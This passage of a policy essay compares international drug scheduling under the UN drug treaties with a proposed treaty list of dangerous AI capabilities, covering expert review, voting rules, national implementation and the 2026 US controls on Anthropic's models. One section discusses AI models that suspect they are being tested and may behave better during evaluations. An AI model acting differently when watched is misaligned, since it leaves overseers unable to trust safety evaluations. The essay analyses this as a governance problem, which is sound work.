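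Even on this more cautious reading, a major funder threatened to cut WHO's money over a scientific finding, and the full study stayed unpublished. The academics who reviewed coca leaf for WHO in 2025 concluded that newer research was consistent with the study's finding on the leaf. Their review did not test the more surprising claim about occasional cocaine use.

WHO's 2010 rules offer some protection because they require staff to post critical reviews before each meeting. An AI treaty could go further and set a deadline for publishing every study its committee commissions. Governments that disagreed could attach their objections but could not delay publication by arguing over the choice of reviewers.

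### Disputes over who advises

WHO recommends controls on drugs under the 1961 and 1971 treaties, while the Narcotics Board recommends controls on precursors under the 1988 treaty. The two bodies clashed over ketamine, which is cheap, easy to use and often the only anaesthetic available in poorer countries. People also take it recreationally as a hallucinogen.

In its report for 2004, the Narcotics Board urged governments to consider starting the procedure for international control of ketamine. The Expert Committee reviewed the drug in 2006, found very few reports of dependence in humans and concluded that the evidence did not justify scheduling. The Narcotics Board then used its annual reports to urge all countries to control ketamine under their own laws. WHO's representative told the Commission that his organisation was "astonished", and asked governments to ignore the call. WHO's 2012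 review document warned that a form of international control was emerging without any scientific assessment, and said that the Narcotics Board had "no mandate at all" to bring this about. The committee again advised against scheduling.

The Narcotics Board was responding to a real problem. At the 2012 meeting, its representatives and those of UNODC described growing illicit production in China and India, and China had reported chronic use among young adults, some of whom had damaged their urinary tracts. This was relevant evidence for the Expert Committee to weigh. The difficulty was that the Narcotics Board kept campaigning for controls after the committee had weighed it and declined to recommend them.

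Officials have also intervened before a recommendation reached the Commission. The Expert Committee once recommended moving dronabinol, a medicine closely related to the main active ingredient of cannabis, to the least restrictive schedule of the 1971 treaty. The head of UNODC asked WHO to reconsider, and WHO never forwarded the recommendation to the Commission. In 2006 the committee proposed a smaller change instead.

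The bodies also overlap. WHO nominates candidates for three of the thirteen seats on the Narcotics Board, and in 1992 the Narcotics Board's president was also a member of the Expert Committee. When the committee considered coca leaf in 2025, observers from the Narcotics Board, UNODC and WHO's legal office advised it on what the treaty meant, according to Jelsma. Campaigners also wanted someone with Indigenous expertise or an observer from the UN human rights office to attend. WOLA, a Washington research and advocacy group that works on Latin America, reports that this idea was "categorically rejected".

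The Narcotics Board and UNODC attended, as WHO's rules allow. But the coca recommendation depended on the disputed reading of "convertible", and legal advice on such a point ought to be public. An AI committee could require written opinions from its legal advisers and publish them with the recommendation, so that governments could see whether a conclusion rested on evidence or on an interpretation of the treaty.

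### What an AI committee would read

Drug reviewers can learn a great deal about a drug without its maker's help. Police seize samples, and a competent laboratory can identify the molecule and measure how strongly it acts on receptors in the nervous system. Published research on related drugs then helps reviewers predict its effects. For AI, the developer holds much of the corresponding evidence. The following table adapts WHO's headings to an AI capability. The adaptation is an inference, since WHO's guidance covers only drugs.

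| Subject in a drug review | Counterpart for an AI capability | Main holders of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and chemistry | Which models have the capability and how developers trained them | Developers |
| Convertibility | The cost of adding the capability to a model or removing its refusals | Developers, and anyone who has downloaded the weights |
| Pharmacology and toxicology | Capability evaluations | Developers and the outside testers they admit |
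| Abuse and public harm | Misuse, accidents and near misses | Developers, victims and police |
| Medical and industrial use | Benefits of the same capability | Users and developers |
| Legal trade and trafficking | Who offers capable models, and who has stolen or copied them | Developers, cloud companies and governments |
| Existing controls | National laws and company safeguards | Governments and developers |

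Outsiders can still learn something by sending requests to a released model, but its safeguards may hide what it can do. Outsiders also cannot test a model that the company has kept for internal use. A committee that relied on public access might not discover a model's dangerous capability until the model was in wide use.

Outside evaluators can see more if a developer gives them access, but other experts may be unable to check their published findings. Suppose an evaluator concludes from a developer's internal data that a new model offers more help with biological weapons than the developer had reported. Before publication, the developer redacts most of the evidence because it could help someone make such a weapon.

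The redaction might well be justified, but an AI committee that received only the published version would have to trust the evaluator's judgement and the developer's decisions about what to remove.

WHO's confidentiality rules suggest a partial solution. Someone who supplies information for a drug review can ask WHO to keep it confidential, but committee members still have access to the information behind the review. An AI committee could likewise read the full evidence and publish a redacted report. The treaty would have to oblige governments to make their developers hand over the evidence, since a company that supplies it voluntarily could later refuse. Governments would probably resist this, because the committee's members would come from rival countries and the files could contain valuable commercial or military secrets. A small team of members with security clearance might read the most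 sensitive material on the developer's premises and report its findings to the rest of the committee.

### Models that suspect they are in a test

Access to the model itself does not solve every problem, because some advanced models produce text during evaluations saying that they may be in a test.

A sample of fentanyl has the same chemical properties in a laboratory as on the street, but an AI model may behave better when it detects a possible test than it does in ordinary use. A good result is then weaker evidence that the model is safe. If the model's output mentions that it may be in a test, the committee cannot easily rule out that the model behaved better for that reason, although the mention does not prove that it did.

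The problem is more serious for some entries on a capability list than for others. If a model breaks into a test network, it can do so, whether or not it detected signs of a test. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have performed below its ability. The problem is worst for tests of whether a model would act against its operators' wishes, because they measure how it tends to behave. For those entries, a committee would need records of how models behaved in real work, and developers hold most of these too.

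### The AI bodies that already exist

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI resembles the Expert Committee in some respects. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its forty members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the first group in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

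The panel's main task is to write an annual report that draws together existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The resolution requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel cannot recommend a binding restriction. The resolution also gives the panel no right to test models or demand information from developers. The panel could report published findings on a dangerous capability to governments, but it would need a new mandate to advise on a list.

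The EU's scientific panel is closer to what a capability list would require. Under the AI Act, the European Commission selects up to sixty members for their expertise and their independence from AI developers. The panel can issue a "qualified alert" to the EU's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the Act's most closely regulated category.

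An alert can lead the European Commission to investigate, but it does not restrict anything by itself. The Commission can require information from the developer, evaluate the model and appoint experts from the panel to help. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own work. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026. Like the Expert Committee, the panel can therefore start a process that ends in a binding restriction, but the restriction would apply to a particular model in one market rather than add a capability to a standing list.

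National AI security institutes have the best access to models. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, employs its own technical staff, and has tested some models before release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the national standards agency and also tests models by agreement with developers. Both can advise their governments to act, but neither is a regulator or has a formal role in proposing binding international restrictions.

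These institutes could supply an AI committee with evidence, as laboratories and the UN's early-warning system do for WHO. They would test models and send the results to the committee, which would compare them and make recommendations. Since an institute might be reluctant to report a danger in its own country's leading models, a second institute from another country should repeat the most important tests. Developers would then have to let foreign government testers examine their models, which voluntary agreements with their own governments do not oblige them to do.

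## The vote that changes the list

A WHO recommendation binds nobody until governments have voted on it. In the Commission, a WHO representative introduces the recommendation, and the chair asks members in favour to raise their country's sign, then those against, then those abstaining. Members vote on each substance separately and can explain their votes only afterwards. An AI treaty would also need rules for this step, and the drug treaties offer more than one model because the Commission's voting rules differ between them.

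### The rules in the three drug treaties

The table summarises the rules as UNODC describes them.

| | Single Convention (1961) | Psychotropic substances (1971) | Precursors (1988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | WHO | WHO | Narcotics Board |
| Majority needed | More than half of the members voting for or against | Two-thirds of all members, which is 36 of 53 | Two-thirds of all members, which is 36 of 53 |
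| How far the Commission may depart from the advice | It can only accept or reject the recommendation | It can list a substance, refuse to list it or choose another schedule, but must accept WHO's medical and scientific findings | It must accept the Narcotics Board's scientific findings, but also considers governments' comments and other factors |
| When a decision takes effect | When each state receives notice of it | 180 days after the notice | 180 days after the notice |
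| Appeal to the Economic and Social Council | Any party, within 90 days | Any party, within 180 days | Any party, within 180 days |

Under the Single Convention, the Commission can act only on a WHO recommendation, so either WHO or governments can stop a new listing. The Commission cannot choose a different schedule or rewrite the proposal. The 1971 treaty gives governments more freedom. They can refuse a listing for economic, social, legal or administrative reasons, or list a substance against WHO's advice, as long as they do not act arbitrarily. They can also postpone the vote and ask WHO for more information.

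For AI, the narrower rule would make it harder for a majority of governments to use the list to hold back a rival country's industry, because they could not list a capability without an expert recommendation. But experts who were deadlocked, or had no money to meet, could block a listing that most governments wanted.

The 1971 treaty gives the Commission wider discretion but requires a higher majority. The Single Convention does not specify a majority, so the Commission applies the standard rule for UN bodies of its kind, which ignores abstentions. Under the 1971 treaty, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the number of votes required stays at 36. The next table compares the two rules using the Commission's real 27 to 25 vote on cannabis in 2020 and other, hypothetical results.

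| For | Against | Abstaining | Under the Single Convention | Under the 1971 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 17 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| 35 | 0 | 18 | Passes | Fails |
| 27 | 25 | 1 | Passes | Fails |
| 20 | 15 | 18 | Passes | Fails |

Eighteen countries can therefore block a change under the 1971 treaty by abstaining or staying away. Under the Single Convention, a vote of ten to nine would bind every party if the other 34 members abstained. Abstentions might be common in an AI commission, since most countries have no leading AI developer and some would not want to offend either the United States or China. Requiring a simple majority of those voting could then leave the decision to a handful of states, while requiring two-thirds of all members would let a powerful country defeat a proposal by persuading others to abstain.

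The higher majority also makes old decisions harder to reverse, because removing a substance from the 1971 schedules takes 36 votes too. An AI treaty could require a two-thirds majority to add a capability but only a simple majority to remove one. That would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would also make it easier for industry to lobby for removals.

The treaties differ in how much time they give states to prepare. A decision under the Single Convention applies to each state as soon as it receives the notice. The 1971 treaty allows 180 days, and during that time a government can declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls. A government that does so must still apply a core set of them.

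Appeals go to the Economic and Social Council, which has 54 member states, so one group of governments reviews the work of another. The Council can alter a decision, which formally gives it more freedom than the Commission has under the Single Convention. The original decision stays in force during the review, so a state cannot delay a listing by appealing. An AI treaty might instead send appeals about evidence to a second panel of experts and leave only political objections to governments.

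### The cannabis vote

The 1961 Single Convention listed cannabis and cannabis resin in both Schedule I and Schedule IV, alongside heroin. WHO's committees had said in the 1950s that nothing justified the medical use of cannabis. WHO did not begin a formal review until 2016, and its Expert Committee completed it in November 2018. The committee found that cannabis was not particularly liable to produce ill effects like those of the other drugs in Schedule IV. It also found that oral cannabis preparations showed promise for treating pain, epilepsy and muscle stiffness from multiple sclerosis.

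WHO sent the main recommendations to the UN in January 2019, but the Commission did not vote until 2 December 2020. The recommendations were complicated and interdependent, WHO delivered them late, and governments held long rounds of discussion. The pandemic then disrupted preparations for the vote. The Commission voted on four recommendations.

| WHO's recommendation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
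|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 | Passed |
| Add THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis, to Schedule I | 23 | 28 | 2 | Failed |
| Delete extracts and tinctures of cannabis from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 | Failed |
| Exempt preparations that are mainly cannabidiol and have no more than 0.2 per cent THC | 6 | 43 | 4 | Failed |

If two of the 27 supporters of the first recommendation had abstained, the vote would have tied and cannabis would have stayed in Schedule IV. Under the 1971 treaty's rule, the 27 votes would have been nine too few.

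Even the successful vote had little legal effect. Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so states must still limit it to medical and scientific use. WHO expected the change to remove some procedural barriers to research.

Four other recommendations never reached a vote. Three of them depended on the Commission first adding THC to Schedule I. THC was already under the 1971 treaty, and WHO wanted to move it so that one treaty would cover cannabis and its main compound. The move would have taken two decisions, one by simple majority to add THC to the Single Convention and one by 36 votes to remove it from the 1971 treaty. With 30 supporters, for example, THC would have ended up under both treaties. If an AI treaty used different majorities for different parts of its list, it should require only a single vote to move an entry from one part to another.

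The defeat of the exemption for cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, shows another weakness of the accept-or-reject rule. A government might have supported an exemption with a different THC limit or clearer wording, but the Commission could not vote on one. It is therefore unclear how many of the 43 governments that voted against the exemption opposed any exemption at all. An AI commission would often face proposals that include numbers, such as a test score or an amount of computing power. It could keep the accept-or-reject rule but let governments return a proposal to the experts once, with written reasons and a deadline for revision.

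### Hungary's votes

Twelve European Union members had votes in the Commission in 2020, and eleven followed the common position the EU had agreed beforehand. Hungary voted against removing cannabis from Schedule IV and against deleting extracts and tinctures from Schedule I. Its representative argued that the Schedule IV change would increase cannabis use and violate national sovereignty, according to Daily News Hungary's *The Hungarian government continues to oppose the use of medical cannabis*.

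Hungary's votes did not decide either result. If Hungary had followed the EU position, the first recommendation would still have passed, by 28 to 24, and the one on extracts would have failed, by 25 to 26.

The European Commission took Hungary to court anyway. In January 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Commission v Hungary (Rescheduling of cannabis)* (2026) that Hungary had broken EU law. An EU law on drug trafficking defines "drug" by reference to the UN treaties, so a change to the schedules can alter EU law directly. The court therefore held that only the EU as a whole could decide how its members should vote. It also refused to consider Hungary's argument that the common position was unlawful, because a state cannot break a rule first and challenge it once proceedings begin.

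Hungary disavowed both votes at the Commission's meeting on 3 December 2026 and acknowledged that it had breached the EU position, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development* (2026), from the newsletter Drug War Chronicle. Pester Lloyd's *Entschuldigung bei der UN-Drogenkommission* (2026) explains that the new Tisza government was returning to the common EU line after its predecessor under Viktor Orbán had departed from it. Hungary's statement did not change the 2020 results.

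If EU law referred to an international list of AI capabilities, the ruling's reasoning would probably require EU members to vote together on changes to it. In a commission like the one that voted in 2020, they would have 12 of the 53 votes, a third of the 36 needed for a two-thirds majority. That would give the EU far more voting power than the United States or China, although most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese.

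### How the ozone and chemical weapons treaties change their lists

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the ozone treaty that Wilson used as a model, has different procedures for tightening an existing control and for adding a new substance. To tighten a control, for example by setting an earlier date for production to end, the parties adopt what the treaty calls an adjustment. They first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, the adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. Once adopted, it binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

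Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To restrict hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, governments had to negotiate an amendment in Kigali in 2016.

The Single Convention gives a majority more power than the Montreal Protocol does, because one vote can put a new drug under control for all parties. States that join the Montreal Protocol know which substances a majority can restrict further. An AI treaty modeled on the Protocol could let a majority tighten the rules for a listed capability, such as helping with cyberattacks, while each state could refuse a new entry. Governments might find this easier to accept, but it would leave a gap if a new kind of danger appeared and some states refused to list it.

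The requirement for support from two groups could also be useful in an AI treaty. The groups might be the countries with leading developers and all other countries, with a majority needed in each. If only the United States and China were in the first group, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals determine what states must declare and what inspectors may examine. Any party can propose a change. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, it takes effect for everyone. A single objection sends the proposal to a conference of all the parties, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

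In March 2018, attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Novichoks were not on the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of them. Russia, which denied British accusations that it was behind the attack, made its own proposal. The conference adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the poisoning. These were the first chemicals added to the schedules since the treaty entered into force in 1997.

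The government that Britain blamed for the attack therefore helped to write the new entries and accepted them. That is an achievement for consensus, but it took a poisoning to start the process. The treaty bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a schedule, so the delay was less dangerous than it might seem. An AI treaty could similarly ban certain harmful uses in general terms and use its list to decide which models need testing and inspection. A slow vote would then postpone inspections, but the harmful uses would already be illegal.

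### Who would decide under the AI proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed rules for changing limits on AI. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. It mainly limits the computing power used to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. It bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps, and requires approval for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

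An Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, governs the agreement by consensus. A technical body can change definitions and thresholds, but each member of the Council can veto its decisions. In urgent cases the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council can also amend the treaty by consensus. Other countries can suggest amendments but have no vote.

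Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the thresholds from short-term pressure to relax them. But consensus also makes the thresholds hard to tighten, because either government could let an emergency change lapse by withholding its approval. This is a serious problem for a limit on computing power because, as the draft's commentary acknowledges, better training methods and data let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A fixed threshold becomes weaker each year, so a state that wants weaker limits only has to block changes.

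The emergency power is still a good idea, and it resembles the provisional control that the drug treaties allow before a final vote. The commentary also suggests borrowing from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes technical changes easier to approve than amendments.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes national regulators instead of an international vote. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, ten times the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft bans training. In each country, an AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and decide which capabilities require a licence. It could also order a model shut down. The board would work with a Scientific Advisory Group but could act without its recommendation, which would give the board much more freedom than the Commission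 has under the Single Convention.

The brief also lists capabilities that every regulator should prohibit. For example, AI systems should not improve other AI systems or be able to escape from the environment in which their developers run them. The brief does not explain how countries would agree to add to these prohibitions. Each country could act without waiting for the others, so the system would be faster than a treaty. But national lists would probably diverge, and developers could move to countries with looser rules.

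Other proposals would begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves specific limits to later agreements called protocols. The Montreal Protocol, for example, was adopted under a 1985 convention on the ozone layer. This approach lets states join before they have settled the hardest questions. However, each protocol normally binds only the states that ratify it, so a framework convention would not produce a revisable list unless one of its protocols allowed binding votes. The Council of Europe's AI convention is stricter, since amendments to it take effect only after every party has accepted them.

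### Whether the United States and China would accept being outvoted

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He added that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The United States is therefore unlikely to let other countries impose robust regulation by vote.

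Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that President Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he had also urged safeguards at the White House in September. China therefore seems more open to international rules, but its support for cooperation doesn't mean it would accept a majority vote that could restrict Chinese developers.

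The two governments have agreed on some things directly. In September they decided to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After the Shenzhen talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. In both cases each government kept full control over what it accepted.

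The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration of 9 November, is further evidence of reluctance. Six countries and ten companies signed it, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The declaration promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no common limits on risk, yet neither the United States nor China signed it.

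China and the United States already belong to the drug treaties, and other states do outvote them. In 2020, China opposed removing cannabis from Schedule IV and the United States supported deleting extracts and tinctures from Schedule I, and both lost. On 3 December 2026, the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted 42 to 2, with three abstentions, to reject an American proposal to delete a reference to the UN's development goals from its agenda, according to *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes Over Development*.

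These defeats did little harm to either country, because none of the three votes forced it to restrict something it wanted to leave alone. The treaty lets states apply stricter controls than it requires, so China could keep its own rules on cannabis. The vote on extracts left the existing controls in place, and the agenda dispute did not impose any. A vote to list an AI capability could force either country to impose unwanted restrictions on one of its most valuable industries.

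### Binding votes or consensus

The main argument for binding votes is that they prevent any single government from blocking changes to the list. The Commission could not have removed cannabis from Schedule IV by consensus, because 25 members were opposed. Requiring consensus would be a worse problem for AI, because the country whose company had just developed a dangerous capability would have the most to lose from a listing and could block it alone.

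Consensus also gives power to governments that do not take part in negotiations. *The 2026 drugs 'omnibus' resolution* (Phillips, 2026) describes how the United States stayed out of months of talks on a UN drugs resolution, then forced a vote on 19 November because the text mentioned gender and the development goals. The American objection alone would have blocked the resolution under a strict consensus rule, but it could not do so here because the UN committee could vote.

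The argument for consensus is that a vote achieves little if the losing states do not carry it out. An AI commission would depend on the American and Chinese governments to inspect and restrict their own developers. If either left the treaty after losing a vote, the list would no longer cover many of the most capable models. The remaining members might also hesitate to restrict their own developers while a competitor outside the treaty kept developing the listed capabilities. Losing a major drug-producing country would harm the Single Convention too, but many other countries would still control drugs within their borders, whereas an AI treaty would depend much more on the few countries with leading developers.

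Consensus is therefore the more realistic rule for outright bans, at least while the United States holds its present position. Binding votes could work for lighter duties, such as testing a model for a listed capability before release or reporting serious incidents. A government that lost such a vote would have to accept some expense and delay, but its companies could still build and sell their models. The treaty could also allow a temporary exemption like the one in the 1971 drug treaty, but require testing and reporting to continue while it lasted.

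## How a listing becomes national law

A vote in the Commission binds governments but not individual chemists or pharmacists. Article 4 of the Single Convention obliges each party to adopt the laws and regulations needed to carry out the treaty. Until a party does so, a newly listed drug may still be legal to make and sell there. An AI treaty would work the same way. Developers would answer to national authorities, so the list's effect would depend on the laws each country passed to implement it.

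### One opioid in two legal systems

U-47700, a synthetic opioid that WHO's experts reviewed in November 2016, entered Schedule I of the Single Convention in March 2017. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had already banned it temporarily. To make the ban permanent, the DEA used section 811(d) of the Controlled Substances Act, the main American drug law.

Normally, the US government can permanently control a drug only after a scientific evaluation by its health officials, formal findings on abuse and medical use, and an opportunity for a hearing. Section 811(d) removes those steps when the Single Convention requires control. The Attorney General, who has delegated the task to the DEA, must then issue an order, choosing the American schedule that best meets the treaty obligation. The DEA issued its order on U-47700 in April 2018.

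The United Kingdom has no such shortcut. To change the list of controlled drugs under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers must consult the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, an expert body that the act created, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the change. U-47700 came under the act in 2017 as a Class A drug, the class with the heaviest penalties. Ministers do not have to follow the council's advice. In 2009, for example, the government moved cannabis up to Class B although the council had advised leaving it in Class C.

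The European Union leaves most of the classification to its members. *Classification of controlled drugs*, from the EU's drugs agency (EUDA), explains that EU law creates no classes of its own for narcotic drugs and that member states follow the UN treaties. The EU can act on a new drug before the UN does. After a risk assessment, the European Commission can propose controlling the drug, and member states have six months to apply the resulting decision. The EU has controlled more than 25 substances this way since 1997.

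An AI treaty could use either the American or the British approach. A provision like section 811(d) would put new entries into force quickly, but a legislature would have to agree in advance to let a vote abroad change domestic law. Congress accepted this for drug treaties that were already in force in 1970, but it might be less willing to do so for an industry as valuable as AI. Under the British approach, Parliament could delay or reject an entry. A rejection would put the country in breach of the treaty, but the capability would remain unrestricted there.

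### Where national classes differ

National classes do not have to match the international schedules, as three familiar drugs illustrate.

| Drug | Single Convention | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin | Schedules I and IV | Schedule I | Class A |
| Morphine | Schedule I | Schedule II | Class A |
| Codeine | Schedule II | Schedule II, or a lighter schedule for some combination medicines | Class B |

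Schedule I of the Single Convention includes essential medicines, while the American Schedule I is for drugs with no accepted medical use. The British classes mainly set criminal penalties, and separate regulations govern how doctors and pharmacists handle each drug. The treaty permits these differences because it sets a minimum level of control.

National politics also affects which schedule a drug is placed in. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, describe a December 2025 order in which President Trump told the Attorney General to finish moving marijuana to US Schedule III as fast as the law allowed. They argue that drug policy involves political questions that no group of experts can answer, and propose taking scheduling away from the DEA and giving more people a say, including those who use or prescribe the drugs.

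This argument suggests that an AI treaty should leave some choices to each country. Experts can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid, but they have no special authority to decide how much inconvenience security researchers should accept to prevent such an attack. The treaty could set minimum duties for each listed capability and leave penalties and stricter rules to national law.

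### The duties a listing brings

Once a drug is in Schedule I, a company needs a government licence to manufacture, trade or distribute it. Every cross-border shipment requires an import authorisation from one government and an export authorisation from the other. Governments must supervise and inspect the companies, which must keep records of their transactions. Patients need a prescription. UNODC notes that doctors do not have to keep transaction records, because the treaty does not count them as traders.

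Governments also send the Narcotics Board a yearly estimate of their needs. It covers the amounts that patients and researchers will consume, that manufacturers will turn into other drugs, and that the country will hold in stock. For synthetic drugs, it also includes the number of factories and how much each will make. Governments later report the actual figures for manufacture, consumption, seizures and stocks once a year, and for imports and exports every quarter.

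The lighter schedules remove some duties. For Schedule II drugs, the treaty does not require prescriptions or make pharmacists record retail sales, but manufacturers still need a licence and each international shipment still needs authorisation. An AI treaty could similarly require a licence to develop any model with a listed capability, but require developers to check users' identities only for the most dangerous capabilities.

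### How the Narcotics Board checks the figures

The Narcotics Board can use the estimates and reports to look for missing drugs. Suppose a country starts the year with 20 kilograms of morphine, manufactures 100 and imports 30. It reports that patients consumed 70 kilograms and that it exported 40, so it should have 40 left. If it has only 25, the Board can ask what happened to the other 15. The Board can also compare the exporter's and importer's reports of each trade. If one country reports exporting 40 kilograms to a neighbour that reports receiving 30, either somebody has made an error or 10 kilograms have disappeared.

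The estimates also limit supply. Under Article 21, a country's manufacture and imports together must not exceed the amount it needs for consumption, processing, exports and stocks. If other countries have exported more of a drug to it than its estimates allow, the Board can notify them. They must then stop exporting the drug to that country for the rest of the year, with exceptions such as shipments that are essential for treating the sick. The Board can set an estimate for a government that fails to send one, so the limit still applies.

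For more serious failures, Article 14 lets the Board ask a government for an explanation, propose consultations, and call on it to correct the problem. If that does not work, the Board can bring the matter to the attention of the other parties, the Commission and the Economic and Social Council. Its strongest measure is to recommend that other countries stop trading drugs with the offender. Those countries can ignore the recommendation, because the delegates of 1961 refused to let the Board impose embargoes. The Board also cannot fine anyone, or send inspectors into a factory without the government's consent.

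### Licences, transfers and computing power

Each of these duties has a possible counterpart for AI. The mapping below is an inference from the drug treaty.

| Duty for drugs | Possible duty for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to manufacture or trade | Licence to train or offer models with a listed capability | A developer may not know before training what the model will be able to do |
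| Authorisation for each import and export | Authorisation for each transfer of model weights | People abroad can use a model without receiving its weights |
| Records of transactions | Records of large training runs and of everyone with access to the weights | The records contain commercial secrets |
| Inspection of premises and stocks | Inspection of data centres | Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can tell what the chips are computing |
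| Annual estimates and reports | Planned and actual use of computing power | The same chips can train a new model or serve an existing one |

The comparison between drugs and AI is weakest for stocks. A factory that exports ten kilograms of morphine has ten kilograms less, but a developer that sends a model's weights to another company still has the complete model. A thief can also copy the weights without removing the original, so counting the developer's holdings would not reveal the theft. An estimate of national need would be equally meaningless, because anyone with one copy can make as many more as people want.

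Authorisations would still be useful while a developer keeps the weights secret. The developer could record who has access to each copy, and governments could approve a transfer to a foreign data centre as they approve a shipment of morphine. Once the developer publishes the weights, however, there are no longer separate transfers to authorise.

Computing power is more like a drug, since a chip can do only so much work in a given time. For example, a data centre that runs 10,000 chips continuously for thirty days provides 7.2 million chip-hours. If the operator reports five million chip-hours of licensed training, inspectors can ask how it used the other 2.2 million. The operator might have used them innocently, such as to run existing models for customers, but it would need records to show this. An international body could compare these reports with figures on chip sales, much as the Narcotics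 Board compares exports with imports.

These accounts would reveal large unreported training runs, but not whether a model had a listed capability. They would also miss more as better training methods reduce the computing power developers need, so they could only supplement capability evaluations.

National authorities inspect drug companies, and the Narcotics Board relies on the figures they send. This is tolerable for drugs because a false report by one government usually concerns a small part of the world supply, but a government could hide the world's most capable AI model by misreporting one large data centre. An AI treaty would therefore probably need international inspectors, which the Single Convention does not provide.

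### Existing laws that could receive a list

The EU's AI Act already has a procedure for changing which general-purpose models it regulates most closely. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can change that threshold, and the criteria it uses to designate other models, through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers the AI Act gives it. Either the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents member governments, can block a delegated act by objecting, normally within three months.

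The criteria include results from capability tests, so the European Commission could probably add a test for a capability listed in a treaty. Models that met the criteria would come under the duties already in the act, including assessing risks and reporting serious incidents. A ban would need new legislation, because this power only determines which models are in the category.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models (those trained with more than 10^26 operations), has a weaker procedure. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's main definitions. The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards, so it could consider a treaty list. But the state legislature would have to pass any change, and the definitions concern computing power and revenue, not particular capabilities.

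*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would fit a graded list better. Federal agencies would set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. If Congress adopted such a scheme, an agency could implement a new international entry by assigning it to a level, without writing new safeguards.

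### The American controls on Fable and Mythos

In 2026 the United States restricted two AI models without a list of restricted capabilities. The process began in April, when the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

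The order directed agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies were also to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. Nothing in that section of the order, it stated, authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

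A week later, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from letting any foreign national use either model without an export licence, even inside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the restriction covered its own foreign employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone.

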